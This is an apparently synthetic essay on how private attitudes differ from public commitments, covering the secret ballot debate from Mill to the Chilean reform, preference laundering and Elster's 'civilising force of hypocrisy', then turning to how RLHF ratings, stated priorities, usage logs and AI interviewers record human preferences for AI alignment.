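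What people regret is also evidence of what they value. The weak-willed drinker regrets drinking the whisky, while the insincere one regrets only that his wife found the receipt. His wife would struggle to tell the difference from his apology, but she might learn something from whether he ever confesses to a drink she hadn't discovered. Remorse has limits as evidence, as the opioid seller illustrates. If a man feels terrible every time, makes a donation, feels better and carries on, his guilt shows that he recognises the norm, but it helps him live with his conduct instead of changing it.

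A person's response to criticism is hard to fake for long. Someone who is committed to a norm may be hurt or defensive at first, but usually comes to judge themselves as they would anyone else, and does something to make the next failure less likely. Someone who is pretending has more reason to attack the critic or quietly redefine the norm. A self-deceived drinker redefines it sincerely when he explains that wine with a meal is not really drinking. But some objections to criticism are legitimate, because the critic may have the facts wrong or the person may have found a good reason to revise the norm. A person who has revised the norm should be willing to say so openly and apply the new version to others.

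The woman who has spoken up for equality at work for ten years, and who notices flashes of prejudice in herself, does fairly well by these standards if her dismay at that prejudice is private. Nobody rewards her for it, and she would have no reason to feel it if she were only pretending to value equality. But feeling dismay requires little of her. Suppose she now runs a department, and an audit finds that she pays the women in it 6 per cent less than men doing the same work. She could raise their pay out of a budget she had hoped to spend on something else, and ask someone else to check next year's figures. If she gives a talk about unconscious bias instead and leaves the salaries alone, her colleagues would have good reason to doubt that equality guides her conduct as much as she says.

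Frank distrusts feedback from women without noticing, so he cannot feel remorse about it. His silence so far is therefore no evidence that he is insincere. Observers can begin to test his sincerity when a colleague shows him five years of his appraisals. Even then, those who share his politics may see an honest man with a blind spot, while his opponents may see a fraud. To reduce the influence of their politics, observers could agree, before Frank replies, on what they would expect a committed person to do, and ask whether they would expect the same of someone whose principles they disliked.

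## Which should count in votes and public decisions?

Election officials have to count votes without waiting to see whether people's later actions match them, so whoever designs an election must decide beforehand whether anyone will see how each person votes. An open vote is close to a public commitment because others can ask the voter to defend it, while a secret vote leaves more room for private attitudes. Vandamme notes in *Voting Secrecy and the Right to Justification* (2017) that every democracy now uses the secret ballot in general elections. Many people in the nineteenth century thought it cowardly or selfish, and some philosophers still want to replace it.

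### Mill's case for open voting

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), opposed the secret ballot, which Britain introduced eleven years later. He argues roughly as follows:

1. A vote gives the voter power over other people.
2. Nobody has a moral right to power over others, so voters hold that power in trust for the public.
3. Voters therefore have a duty to vote for what they honestly think best for the public, just as jurors have a duty to give an honest verdict.
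4. The public has an interest in how people perform a public duty, so people should perform it where the public can see.
5. People are more likely to vote out of greed, spite or prejudice in secret than in public.
6. In Britain, voters' own selfishness has become a greater danger than pressure from landlords and employers.
7. So voting should normally be open.

Mill asks how anyone could blame a man for selling his vote if it belonged to him as his house does. He does not object to secret ballots in private clubs, where members decide only whom they want to associate with.

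Mill thinks many voters have "two sets of preferences", one on private grounds and one on public grounds, and would like to avow only the public-spirited ones. Both sets belong to the voter, but he thinks only the public-spirited preferences should decide other people's affairs. He imagines a proposal to let married women own property, at a time when women could not vote, and suggests that a man's wife and daughters are entitled to know which side he supports. Mill does not want voters simply to give in to their neighbours. He thinks people who have to defend an unpopular opinion take more care to find good grounds for it.

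The comparison with jurors raises a difficulty because jurors have a duty to the public but deliberate in private. In *The Democratic Duties of Voters*, Lever accepts that voters have duties to people who cannot vote but denies that voters may hold one another to account. She adds in *Mill and the Secret Ballot* that Mill's argument fits badly with the different responsibilities of voters and their representatives. Constituents need to know what a member of parliament has done on their behalf before they decide whether to re-elect her.

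Mill's argument also depends on his claim that the powerful could no longer do much to control votes. He admits that secret voting may be the lesser evil where they can control them, as in the last years of the Roman republic. He also admits that many voters in the English counties still depended on their landlords.

### What landlords could do with an open vote

Chile is an example of such control. Until 1958 each party printed its own ballots, so voters had to ask for the ballot of the party they wanted. Only literate people could register, so owners of large estates taught their workers to sign their names and then went to the polls with them. Many of these workers were *inquilinos*, permanent labourers who lived on the estate and were generally better off than the migrant workers outside it.

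*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why having a relatively good job made an inquilino easier to control. Employers often pay more than workers could earn elsewhere so that workers will fear losing their jobs and work hard. A landlord who can see how his workers vote can use the same fear to control their votes at little extra cost.

In 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper listing all the parties. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties that landowners traditionally supported lost 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos (workers living on landowners' estates) were more numerous than in the median municipality, and 16.2 points elsewhere. In the province of Colchagua, these parties' vote share fell from 70.2 to 22.5 per cent.

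Besides the move to secret ballots, many more people registered to vote in those years, and the Christian Democrats, a newer party, won support in the countryside. Baland and Robinson also had to infer how inquilinos voted from the totals for whole municipalities. But the result is what Chilean politicians had expected. During the debate on the reform, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that without the old law his party would have 18 senators instead of 9. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, also quotes a follow-up study which found that land prices fell by about 26 per cent in areas where landlords had controlled many workers' votes, presumably because an estate no longer came with those votes.

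An inquilino's Conservative vote before 1958 was better evidence of his landlord's preference than of his own. Kuran describes this kind of falsification under pressure, and secrecy was a good remedy for it.

Secrecy has to be real, though, and voters have to believe in it. Baland and Robinson cite research on France before 1913, where officials could often identify a vote by the thickness, colour or size of the paper, and told local notables. YouGov's *Does A Secret Ballot Protect Individuals From Political Advocacy In The Workplace?* (2012) describes an experiment with Americans who had registered but never voted. When researchers assured them that their votes would be private, turnout in midterm elections rose from 17 to 20.5 per cent. Vandamme reports that governments won 92 per cent of recorded elections with public voting and 76 per cent of those with secret voting. Secrecy may explain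 some of that gap, but countries with secret ballots probably also differed from the others in many ways.

### Proposals to reopen the vote

Brennan and Pettit revived Mill's case in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). They distinguish a preference ideal, on which people vote for the outcome they want, all things considered, including their private interests, from a judgement ideal, on which people vote for what they think is best for everyone. Two people who disagree about what is best for everyone have something to argue about, because at least one of them must be wrong, which need not be true of people who only have different preferences.

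Some argue that even a secret ballot does not reliably record what voters privately want, because people give up so little by using their vote to express something else. A well-off man might gain from lower taxes but vote to raise them so that he can honestly tell his friends he did.

Open voting would give people a reason to vote in a way they could defend in conversation. "It suits me" is a poor answer to someone who says a policy will harm the country. Brennan and Pettit propose that several people should vote at once and enter different booths for different candidates. Nobody would keep a record, but friends and colleagues might always find out how someone voted.

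Manin, in *Open Voting in General Elections*, objects that in practice voters would be watched by people who know them rather than by the general public. If anyone could look up millions of votes, people would check how their relatives, colleagues and neighbours had voted, and these observers are no less selfish or prejudiced than the voters. Brennan and Pettit's scheme avoids searchable records, but the audience would still be people who know the voter. They reply that most people's acquaintances have opinions too varied for a voter to please them all. That may be true of a teacher in a large city, but it is less likely to be true of an inquilino (a Chilean tenant labourer), whose neighbours all worked for the same landlord.

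Manin also points out that buying a vote is less risky for a candidate who can check how it was cast. Brennan and Pettit think no party could afford to bribe enough people in a large electorate, but the Chilean case suggests that a party could spend less by dealing with one landlord instead of hundreds of workers. Brennan and Pettit would answer that unions and stronger laws now protect employees, and they accept secrecy where intimidation persists, as it did in Northern Ireland when they wrote. Vandamme suspects that the secret ballot helped to make intimidation so rare. If so, abolishing it because intimidation is rare would be like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because one is still dry, a comparison the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg made in another voting dispute.

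Engelen and Nys (2013), in *Against the Secret Ballot*, also want voters to answer for their choices, but they take more account of the harm shame can do. As Vandamme describes their plan, people would vote in secret, and about one in a hundred would later have to reveal and defend their votes in small assemblies of randomly chosen strangers. Voters would not know in advance whether they would have to do this. In France, it would involve about 450,000 people.

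Vandamme fears that having to defend their votes in public would keep people away from the polls, particularly poorer people who doubt that they could do it. He would keep votes secret but ask people to tick their reasons on the ballot paper, then publish the reasons. This would protect voters from pressure by their employers and let the public discuss the reasons given. But a man who voted for a tax cut because he wanted the money could tick "good for jobs", and nobody could question him about it because his ballot is secret.

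### Consumers and citizens

The American philosopher Mark Sagoff describes a similar division between private and public preferences in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. But when Sagoff asked whether the government had been right to approve the plan, nearly all of them condemned it.

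In Sagoff's terms, the students wanted the resort as consumers and opposed it as citizens. An economist who added up what visitors would pay might conclude that the resort should go ahead. Sagoff thinks this treats the students' objection as another personal want, when it was an opinion about what the country should protect. People should judge an opinion by whether it is right, not by how much its holder would pay to have it prevail.

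In Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, the economist Raymond Kopp replies that preferences can include ethical concerns. An economist could therefore count a student's wish to leave the valley alone, even if she never planned to go there. This answers the charge that economists must ignore such concerns, but it leaves open what they should do when a student's objection rests on a mistake, such as a false belief that the resort would drain a lake.

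Sagoff's contrast between consumer and citizen differs from the contrast between private and public. The students gave all their answers in front of one another and their environmental ethics teacher, so some may have condemned the resort because everyone else did. A student who sincerely opposed it could also vote against it in a secret-ballot referendum.

There is good evidence that people vote as citizens even when the ballot is secret. Brennan and Pettit cite research by Kinder and Kiewiet, who found that Americans judged governments much more by the state of the national economy than by their own finances. Vandamme cites a 2006 survey of Flemish voters, in which people's own worries likewise had little to do with how they judged the state of society. Such voters may expect to benefit from a strong economy themselves, so they are not necessarily generous. Still, these findings weaken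 Mill's claim that voters will think about the public only if others can see how they vote.

### Leaving some preferences out

Institutions can also decide which preferences to count once people have expressed them. A government that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible would have to give some weight to a sadist's wish to hurt someone. Most liberals would protect the victim with a right, which rules out certain decisions however many people want them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin would instead leave the sadist's wish out of the calculation, which he calls "laundering preferences".

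Goodin looks for grounds to do this in the person's other preferences. For example, he takes smokers' repeated failed attempts to quit as better evidence of what they want than the cigarettes they buy. He therefore thinks a government that discourages smoking can still claim to respect their preferences. By the same reasoning, a government could give more weight to the drinker's pledge than to what he spends on whisky.

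Other theorists have gone further and wanted to discount preferences that rest on bad information, are malicious, or do not concern the person's own interests, as Kreitner explains in *Anti-preferences*. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses political, moral and altruistic preferences under the same heading. These proposals can conflict with Sagoff's. If a government ignored every preference about how other people live, a majority could not use its numbers to suppress a minority's religion. But the government would also have to ignore the students' objections to a resort that other people would enjoy, while still counting their wish to ski there.

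Someone therefore has to decide which preferences to leave out. Goodin suggests public officials, who do not share the smoker's craving and have to plan for risks that individuals prefer not to think about. Voters can remove officials who judge badly.

However, a government that can declare some preferences unfit to count will be tempted to start with those of its critics. Even honest officials may go wrong, because the experiments that Lee and Feldman repeated suggest that people tend to see whatever they approve of in someone as that person's true self. Asking for evidence from the smoker's own life, such as his attempts to stop, reduces this risk. Elections are a further safeguard, but only if officials cannot discount the votes against them or find out who cast them.

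### The civilising force of hypocrisy

People also clean up their own preferences when they have to argue for them in public. Jon Elster calls this the "civilising force of hypocrisy" and describes how it can work even when the people arguing are selfish. His earlier paper *The Market and the Forum* (1986) contrasts views of politics that treat the secret vote as the decisive act with views that deny that politics is private.

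Suppose a factory owner on a town council wants a lower tax on his own factory. Saying so would embarrass him and lose him the vote, so he proposes a lower tax for every firm that trains apprentices, as his does. His motive has not changed, but his proposal helps some of his competitors and gives other firms a reason to train people. If he had written it so that only his factory qualified, the other councillors would have recognized his motive. And if he closes his training scheme next year, they can tell him that he no longer deserves the lower rate.

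The argument holds even if the owner never comes to believe in apprenticeships. That is an advantage because, in the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, arguing for a proposal changed people's opinions only slightly. Public argument can therefore improve a decision while making the speaker's words worse evidence of what he values.

Some of Elster's evidence comes from *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), which compares the convention that wrote the United States constitution in 1787 with the French assembly that began work on a constitution in 1789. The Americans met behind closed doors and often bargained frankly over the interests of their states. The French debated in front of spectators and appealed more to principle. This fits the theory, but the two countries faced such different problems that publicity may explain only part of the contrast.

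Publicity also had drawbacks. James Madison, an American delegate, later said that secrecy had let the delegates change their minds, because they would have felt bound to maintain any position they had taken in public. In Paris, deputies who opposed popular measures had reason to fear the crowd. According to a draft of Vermeule's *Open-Secret Voting*, Elster has proposed that the makers of a constitution should deliberate first in secret and then in public.

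Another difficulty is that selfish people can usually find a respectable argument. Elster has written that people could plausibly appeal to well over a hundred norms in wage bargaining, and that a group would have to be unusually inept not to find one in its favour. With so many to choose from, having to name one won't restrain the factory owner much. An audience can also push people in the wrong direction. The Soviet writers who voted to denounce Pasternak did so in public, where the respectable thing to say was that he had betrayed his country.

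### Who can punish the speaker, and who bears the cost?

Secrecy matters most when someone with power over the speaker could punish an honest answer, as when an inquilino could lose his home for voting Socialist. Public reasons deserve more weight when the speaker has power over others and little to fear from them. Members of parliament decide what others must pay or may do, so most parliaments make their votes public.

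Voters fall somewhere in between, because each has a small share of power over everyone else and may depend on an employer or landlord. Mill was right that their votes affect other people, but a landlord who can see his workers' votes may control hundreds of them, while a selfish voter in a secret ballot controls only his own. There is also evidence that people think about the country when they vote in secret, which suggests that secrecy does less harm than Mill feared. A secret ballot does not protect a minority, or people who have no vote, from a majority with the same prejudice. In Mill's example, the voter's wife and daughters would have gained more from being able to vote than from knowing how he voted.

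Smaller groups can use both methods. Vermeule (2015), in *Open-Secret Voting*, suggests that a group could vote once openly and once in secret, and treat the second vote as a second opinion from the same people. Suppose a company's five-member pay committee votes unanimously in the open to raise women's salaries to match men's, but only three to two in secret. If the two who changed sides are junior managers who think the pay figures are wrong but were afraid to contradict the chief executive, the committee should check the figures again. If they are senior managers who would rather keep the money for their own bonuses, the underpaid women can fairly hold them to their public vote.

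## What do the data used to train AI systems record?

Engineers who train AI systems on human judgements rarely have a rule as clear as the secret ballot. Their data can include paid ratings, survey answers, clicks and interviews, which people produced for different audiences and reasons. A system trained on this mixture may learn what people favour in private, what they would defend in public, or something else.

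### How an assistant learns from ratings

An AI assistant starts as a language model, which learns to continue text by predicting the next piece of it in a huge collection of writing. To turn the model into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People known as raters compare two answers to the same request and say which is better, or give each answer a score.
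2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. It can then score answers that no rater has seen.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

In a common version of the second step, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, and predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores mean an even chance. If raters choose A 75 per cent of the time, A's score must be about 1.1 higher than B's. As with changed survey answers, that figure could come from raters who all lean towards A or from a mixture of firm opinions and random picks, and the reward model learns the same difference in both cases.

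Developers also use other methods, such as having an AI model judge answers against a list of written principles, or rewarding correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. Ghafouri and colleagues note that human preferences are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

When a rater compares two answers, the data record which one she prefers but not why. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) adds that raters cannot show how strong their preference is, or separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. A rater may laugh at a cruel joke about a politician and still think that an assistant with millions of users should not tell it. Like Mill's voters, she has two sets of preferences but can give only one answer. She may give it alone, but she is following a company's instructions, and the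 company can check her work.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey about AI, and most of them then talked to several chatbots and rated the answers. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which the user types "Hello" and the assistant offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This looks like a non-attitude, since a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. In PluriHarms, one person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Most people were more consistent. When the same person rated two requests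 that meant the same, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time, though these figures come from only three pairs of requests.

Such inconsistency can change a group's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew simulated panels of five. A request counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above the middle of the scale. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority judgement for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent raters also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so a developer who kept only their ratings would train a stricter assistant.

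The stricter verdicts are not necessarily closer to what people value. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. By this measure, a rater who gives every privacy request a 90 looks more consistent than one who thinks some are dangerous and others harmless, though the second rater may be drawing finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

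### Other sources of evidence

Developers can also ask people directly what they want, record what they do, or invite them to discuss rules for AI together. Each method gives people a different task and a different audience:

| Source | What people do | Who may see it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Judge particular answers, often for pay | The company or researcher who set the task | Why they preferred an answer |
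| Stated priorities | Say what matters to them in general | A researcher or an AI company | How they would apply it to a particular answer |
| Usage logs | Click, buy, linger or leave | The platform, and sometimes friends | Whether they approve of what they did |
| Public deliberation | Discuss rules with other people | The other participants, and perhaps the public | Wishes they would be embarrassed to defend |
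| Confidential interviews | Answer questions and explain their answers | A human or AI interviewer, and whoever reads the transcript | Anything they do not trust the interviewer with |

None of these sources corresponds neatly to a private attitude or a public commitment. A usage log may contain a video someone watched alone and a post they "liked" so that a friend would notice. A survey answer may be confidential and still state a principle that the person upholds everywhere. Interviews can also have a later audience. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences for audio clips that other people would hear.

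### What people say matters and what they rate highly

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM data to compare people's stated priorities with their ratings of chatbot answers. Participants first used sliders to show how important it was to them that a chatbot had qualities such as being factual, creative or safe. In each conversation, up to four chatbots then answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The comparison covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

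Length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings, although the sliders had not mentioned it. Among answers to the same message, an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with about 2 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with about 2 fewer. An assistant trained on these ratings could therefore learn to write long answers even though nobody had named length as a priority.

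Chen and colleagues found a modest link between the priorities participants stated using sliders and the ratings they gave. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants considered strong in it. The researchers had also used names and numbers as a rough sign of factual content, but people who put factual answers high on their list did not give noticeably higher ratings to answers with more of them. This was a poor test of the stated priorities, because names and numbers had little to do with whether participants found an answer factual.

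Specific requests were more informative about length than a slider for helpfulness. Participants who had written in their feedback that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, including in conversations after the request.

Knowing about an individual still hardly improved predictions. A single model for everyone predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher with 65.8 per cent accuracy. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model for everyone raised it by 1.11. Most participants had only about six conversations, which is very little data for learning a person's tastes, and the chatbots dated from late 2023. Chen and colleagues also cite a follow-up with 530 of the same people two years later, in which training a model on each person's own ratings again brought only marginal gains.

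### Instructions or past choices?

An AI agent that acts for someone can learn what they want from their instructions or their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The agent followed the instruction, but the traveller had not thought to rule out long layovers.

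In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, which offered different chances of winning different sums. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their own choices still on the screen. Later they chose between 13 new pairs themselves. The researchers gave one agent each person's earlier choices and another agent the person's instructions, and counted how often each matched the new choices:

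| What the AI agent had | Matched the person's later choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's choices | 74% |

Choices were slightly better than instructions on average, and two well-chosen ones were enough to match the instructions. The AI-written descriptions did about as well as the choices, which suggests that words can convey these preferences but people have trouble finding the right ones. People's own instructions were also much shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for the AI-written descriptions. But when a different AI model wrote the descriptions, they did no better than people's own instructions.

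Choices were the better guide for 46 per cent of people, instructions for 28 per cent, and the rest did equally well with either. Participants also had to decide which agent should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56 per cent picked it, which was not significantly better than chance.

The AI models differed too. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent a person's instructions and past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67 per cent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent.

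### A news feed people would rather have

Social media feeds rely heavily on what users click, share and comment on. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked whether young American adults would want a feed built that way. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts according to what they wanted more of in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, although they had not engaged more with reliable sources while scrolling.

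The researchers interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most one coin. Each arranged posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary young person, such as a liberal activist or a conservative, and explained which values guided the arrangement. The participants then compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by Facebook engagement. Most were more satisfied with the feed they had made. One called the engagement-ranked feed a "war zone", and another said that liking a single conspiracy post had once brought many similar ones.

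Four participants produced something close to the engagement-based feed. Two of them deliberately thought like a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but failed to produce one because they did not know which news sources were reliable.

These results show that people can want something other than what they click on, but not how many people do, because the researchers excluded anyone without a gap between coins and clicks. Participants may have liked their own feed partly because they had made it, and they were speaking to an interviewer who had just asked about their values. Having them design for an imaginary person was intended to make them less anxious to look good, but it meant that nobody used the feed over time. Someone who approves of a feed full of science reporting might stop opening the app after a week.

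### Tastes people can't describe and standards they don't meet

The lottery experiment seems to favour learning from choices and the news study from what people say, partly because the gap between words and choices has a different cause in each. Someone who prefers a safe £10 to a risky £25 may struggle to say how much risk she would accept for how much money, but if she were shown a list of her choices, she would probably agree that they reflected what she wanted. The participant who clicked on the conspiracy post could describe his standard but had not lived up to it, so he would be more likely to say that he wanted less of that kind of content.

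The two studies also measured success differently. Ellis and Huang tested which agent better predicted people's next choices, whereas Kim and colleagues tested which feed people found more satisfying. If Kim and colleagues had tested which feed better predicted the next click, the engagement-based feed might have done better.

Suppose an AI agent does the drinker's weekly shopping and has two years of his receipts. They show which cheese he likes, a preference he might find hard to describe, and a bottle of whisky every Friday. An agent that predicted what he would have done himself would buy both. But if he has since pledged to stop drinking, buying the whisky would not help him keep his word, though the cheese would still please him. The agent could not learn this difference from the receipts. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research, noting that people's true preferences may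 be unclear when they are short-sighted or want to look good.

Some gaps between stated preferences and ratings are harder to classify. A PRISM participant might ask for brief answers and then give the highest rating to a long one. The length may have impressed her against her better judgement, or she may have found that this question needed a longer answer. Only she could say which explanation is right, and she might not be sure.

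### How widely people's wishes differ

Even a perfect record of what each person wanted would not produce a single set of instructions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what the 1,500 people in the PRISM survey wrote, in their own words, about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent. Most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. People also disagreed about whether the system should seem human, and about safety restrictions.

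People sometimes used the same word for different wishes. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted the opinions of experts, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. The last two wishes conflict whenever an unpopular view contradicts the experts. Many people also distinguished between what the system should do by default and what it should do if a user asks, and a comparison between two answers cannot record that distinction.

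People outside the 49 per cent may still have cared about the truth. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people wrote down whatever came to mind first. When participants in the same survey used a slider to rate the importance of factual and informative answers, the average was 89 out of 100. The same people appeared to value truth much more when they rated it directly than when they had to bring it up themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found only moderate agreement when two people independently sorted the same written answers by the values they mentioned.

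Group discussion does not remove the ambiguity. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries agreed that AI for education should be accessible. Nigerian participants understood "accessible" as giving good-quality answers, while Japanese and German participants understood it as adapting teaching to each student.

### Are people more candid with an AI interviewer?

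Interviews can show what people mean by a word like "accessible", and AI systems can now conduct them in huge numbers. According to Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Anthropic said in March 2026 that its AI interviewer had collected views on the future of AI from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. If people speak more freely to a machine, these interviews might reflect their private attitudes more closely than interviews conducted by humans.

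Many people say they feel freer talking to an AI than to a human. Fast Company Middle East reports that after AI-led interviews with French voters and others, about half the participants said they would choose an AI interviewer again, 15 per cent would have preferred a human, and the rest did not mind. The economist Xavier Jaravel, who worked on the study, explained that participants felt the AI would not judge them. In the much smaller *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share. Some also gave shallower answers, apparently because they felt no obligation to keep a human listener interested. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people who answered a follow-up survey were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI as with a human.

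Comfort is only indirect evidence of candour, since a relaxed person can still leave things out. *MimiTalk* (2025) compared what people said to AI and human interviewers, and found them franker with the AI about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. However, human interviewers drew out richer accounts of specific bad experiences.

Other results suggest that people disclose less to a chatbot than to a person. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others did not. Their willingness to share such information averaged 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot, though the difference between the chatbot and the online doctor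 could have been due to chance. The participants only imagined the conversation, but the result makes sense if people tell doctors embarrassing things because they expect help. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a related experiment, in which people revealed more to a chatbot when told it was human.

People also describe themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of this effect, with 13,342 participants, in settings such as job and college applications. Participants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive for an AI than for a human assessor, because they believed that an AI would value analysis more. In one study, people expecting an AI assessment also described themselves as more analytical than people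 expecting no assessment did.

An interviewer can influence opinions as well as record them. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), from IDEA at The Ohio State University, describes an experiment in which people gave more thoughtful answers about politics to an AI interviewer, but explaining their reasons seemed to make their views slightly more polarised. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) similarly found that chatbots obtained more detailed answers in web surveys, but people tended to go along with the chatbot's interpretation of their answers.

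Whether people are more candid with a machine therefore seems to depend on what they risk by being honest. A student who has cheated may prefer an interviewer that cannot be shocked. An employee who privately thinks her firm's equality policy is a waste of money has more reason to worry about who will read the transcript. If her employer runs the AI interviewer, she may give it the same opinion she gives in staff meetings.

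## Which should an AI system follow when the two conflict?

Take an invented example. An AI system drafts the rules of a community of 100 people, and one proposed rule is that everyone should give a tenth of their income to people in need. Forty members support the rule in public and in private, and 30 oppose it in both. The other 30 support it only in public. Some of them fear looking mean. Others would rather keep the money when they think about it alone, but wish they were more generous and are glad that the rule would hold them to it. Suppose 15 of the 30 endorse their public position on reflection, and that reflection changes nobody else's mind:

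| Members | In public | In private | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | For | For | For |
| 30 | Against | Against | Against |
| 30 | For | Against | 15 for, 15 against |
| **Total in favour** | **70** | **40** | **55** |

The rule passes if we count people's public commitments but fails if we count their private attitudes. If we count what people endorse after reflection, it passes when more than 10 of the last 30 endorse it.

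Two polls would not be enough to tell an AI system whose public and private answers differ. If 70 people support a rule in a show of hands and 40 in a secret vote, 30 may support it only in public, or 35 may support it only in public and five only in private. The system would have to match each person's public answer with their private one, which secret ballots exist to prevent. It would then have to ask the people whose answers differ what they think on reflection.

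Asking the 30 people creates a new audience for their answers. Suppose only nine of them endorse the rule, but two others say they do because they worry that the community's leaders will read the transcript. The system counts 11 endorsements, which brings the total to 51, and the rule passes because of the two insincere answers.

### Starting from what people privately want

One argument for following private attitudes is based on the purpose of AI alignment, which is to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. A system can serve people only if its goals trace back to something somebody wants. If a committee's members agree to a written goal just to avoid trouble, a system that pursues that goal serves nobody.

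Statements about the common good can hide what individuals want. Suppose every villager tells an AI system that they want whatever is best for the village. Even a perfect average of their answers would not show whether anyone wants a well. Laws have a similar gap, because they let people with different aims live together without listing those aims. Proponents of this argument would therefore start with what individuals want when nobody is threatening them, including their selfish wants. Some add that engineers who hide their own wants from themselves cannot build such a system, because they will work towards looking good instead of anything they care about.

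The claim about engineers is doubtful. Someone who tells her colleagues what they want to hear about politics may still know that she likes chocolate, and she could still design a good method for learning what other people like. Proponents answer that one falsehood leads to others, as when someone who has to praise a policy also has to deny the harm it does. That is plausible for closely related subjects, but it doesn't show that pressure on one subject corrupts everything a person says.

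People's private wants also conflict. Many people want to rank above their neighbours, and no system can give that to all of them. Proponents reply that chess players want to win but also want a game with rules, so a system could serve the wish for fair rules first and let people compete within them. This is a good reply, but it means private wants are no longer enough, because people have to agree on the rules.

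A person's private wants can also conflict, as the drinker's do, so an AI agent that shops for him would need some other way to choose between them.

### Norms that people can agree on

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. They point out that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences change with context. In their view, an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

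Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize developers for confusing people's judgements about a norm with their overall preferences. That distinction helps explain the 30 members whose private attitudes and public commitments conflict. Such a member may want to keep her money and still sincerely think the donation rule is fair, just as Sagoff's students opposed a resort they would have visited.

Different roles call for different standards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and doctors on diagnosis. A developer who pooled their preferences would lose that difference and might also miss the ethical principles both professions share, such as respect for a patient's autonomy.

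*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which covers institutions as well as AI systems, objects that a record of preferences mixes values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or her family is pressing her. Written statements can be ambiguous in a different way, because people who contribute slogans such as "Family Values" may be showing which side they are on or summarising a considered view about child welfare.

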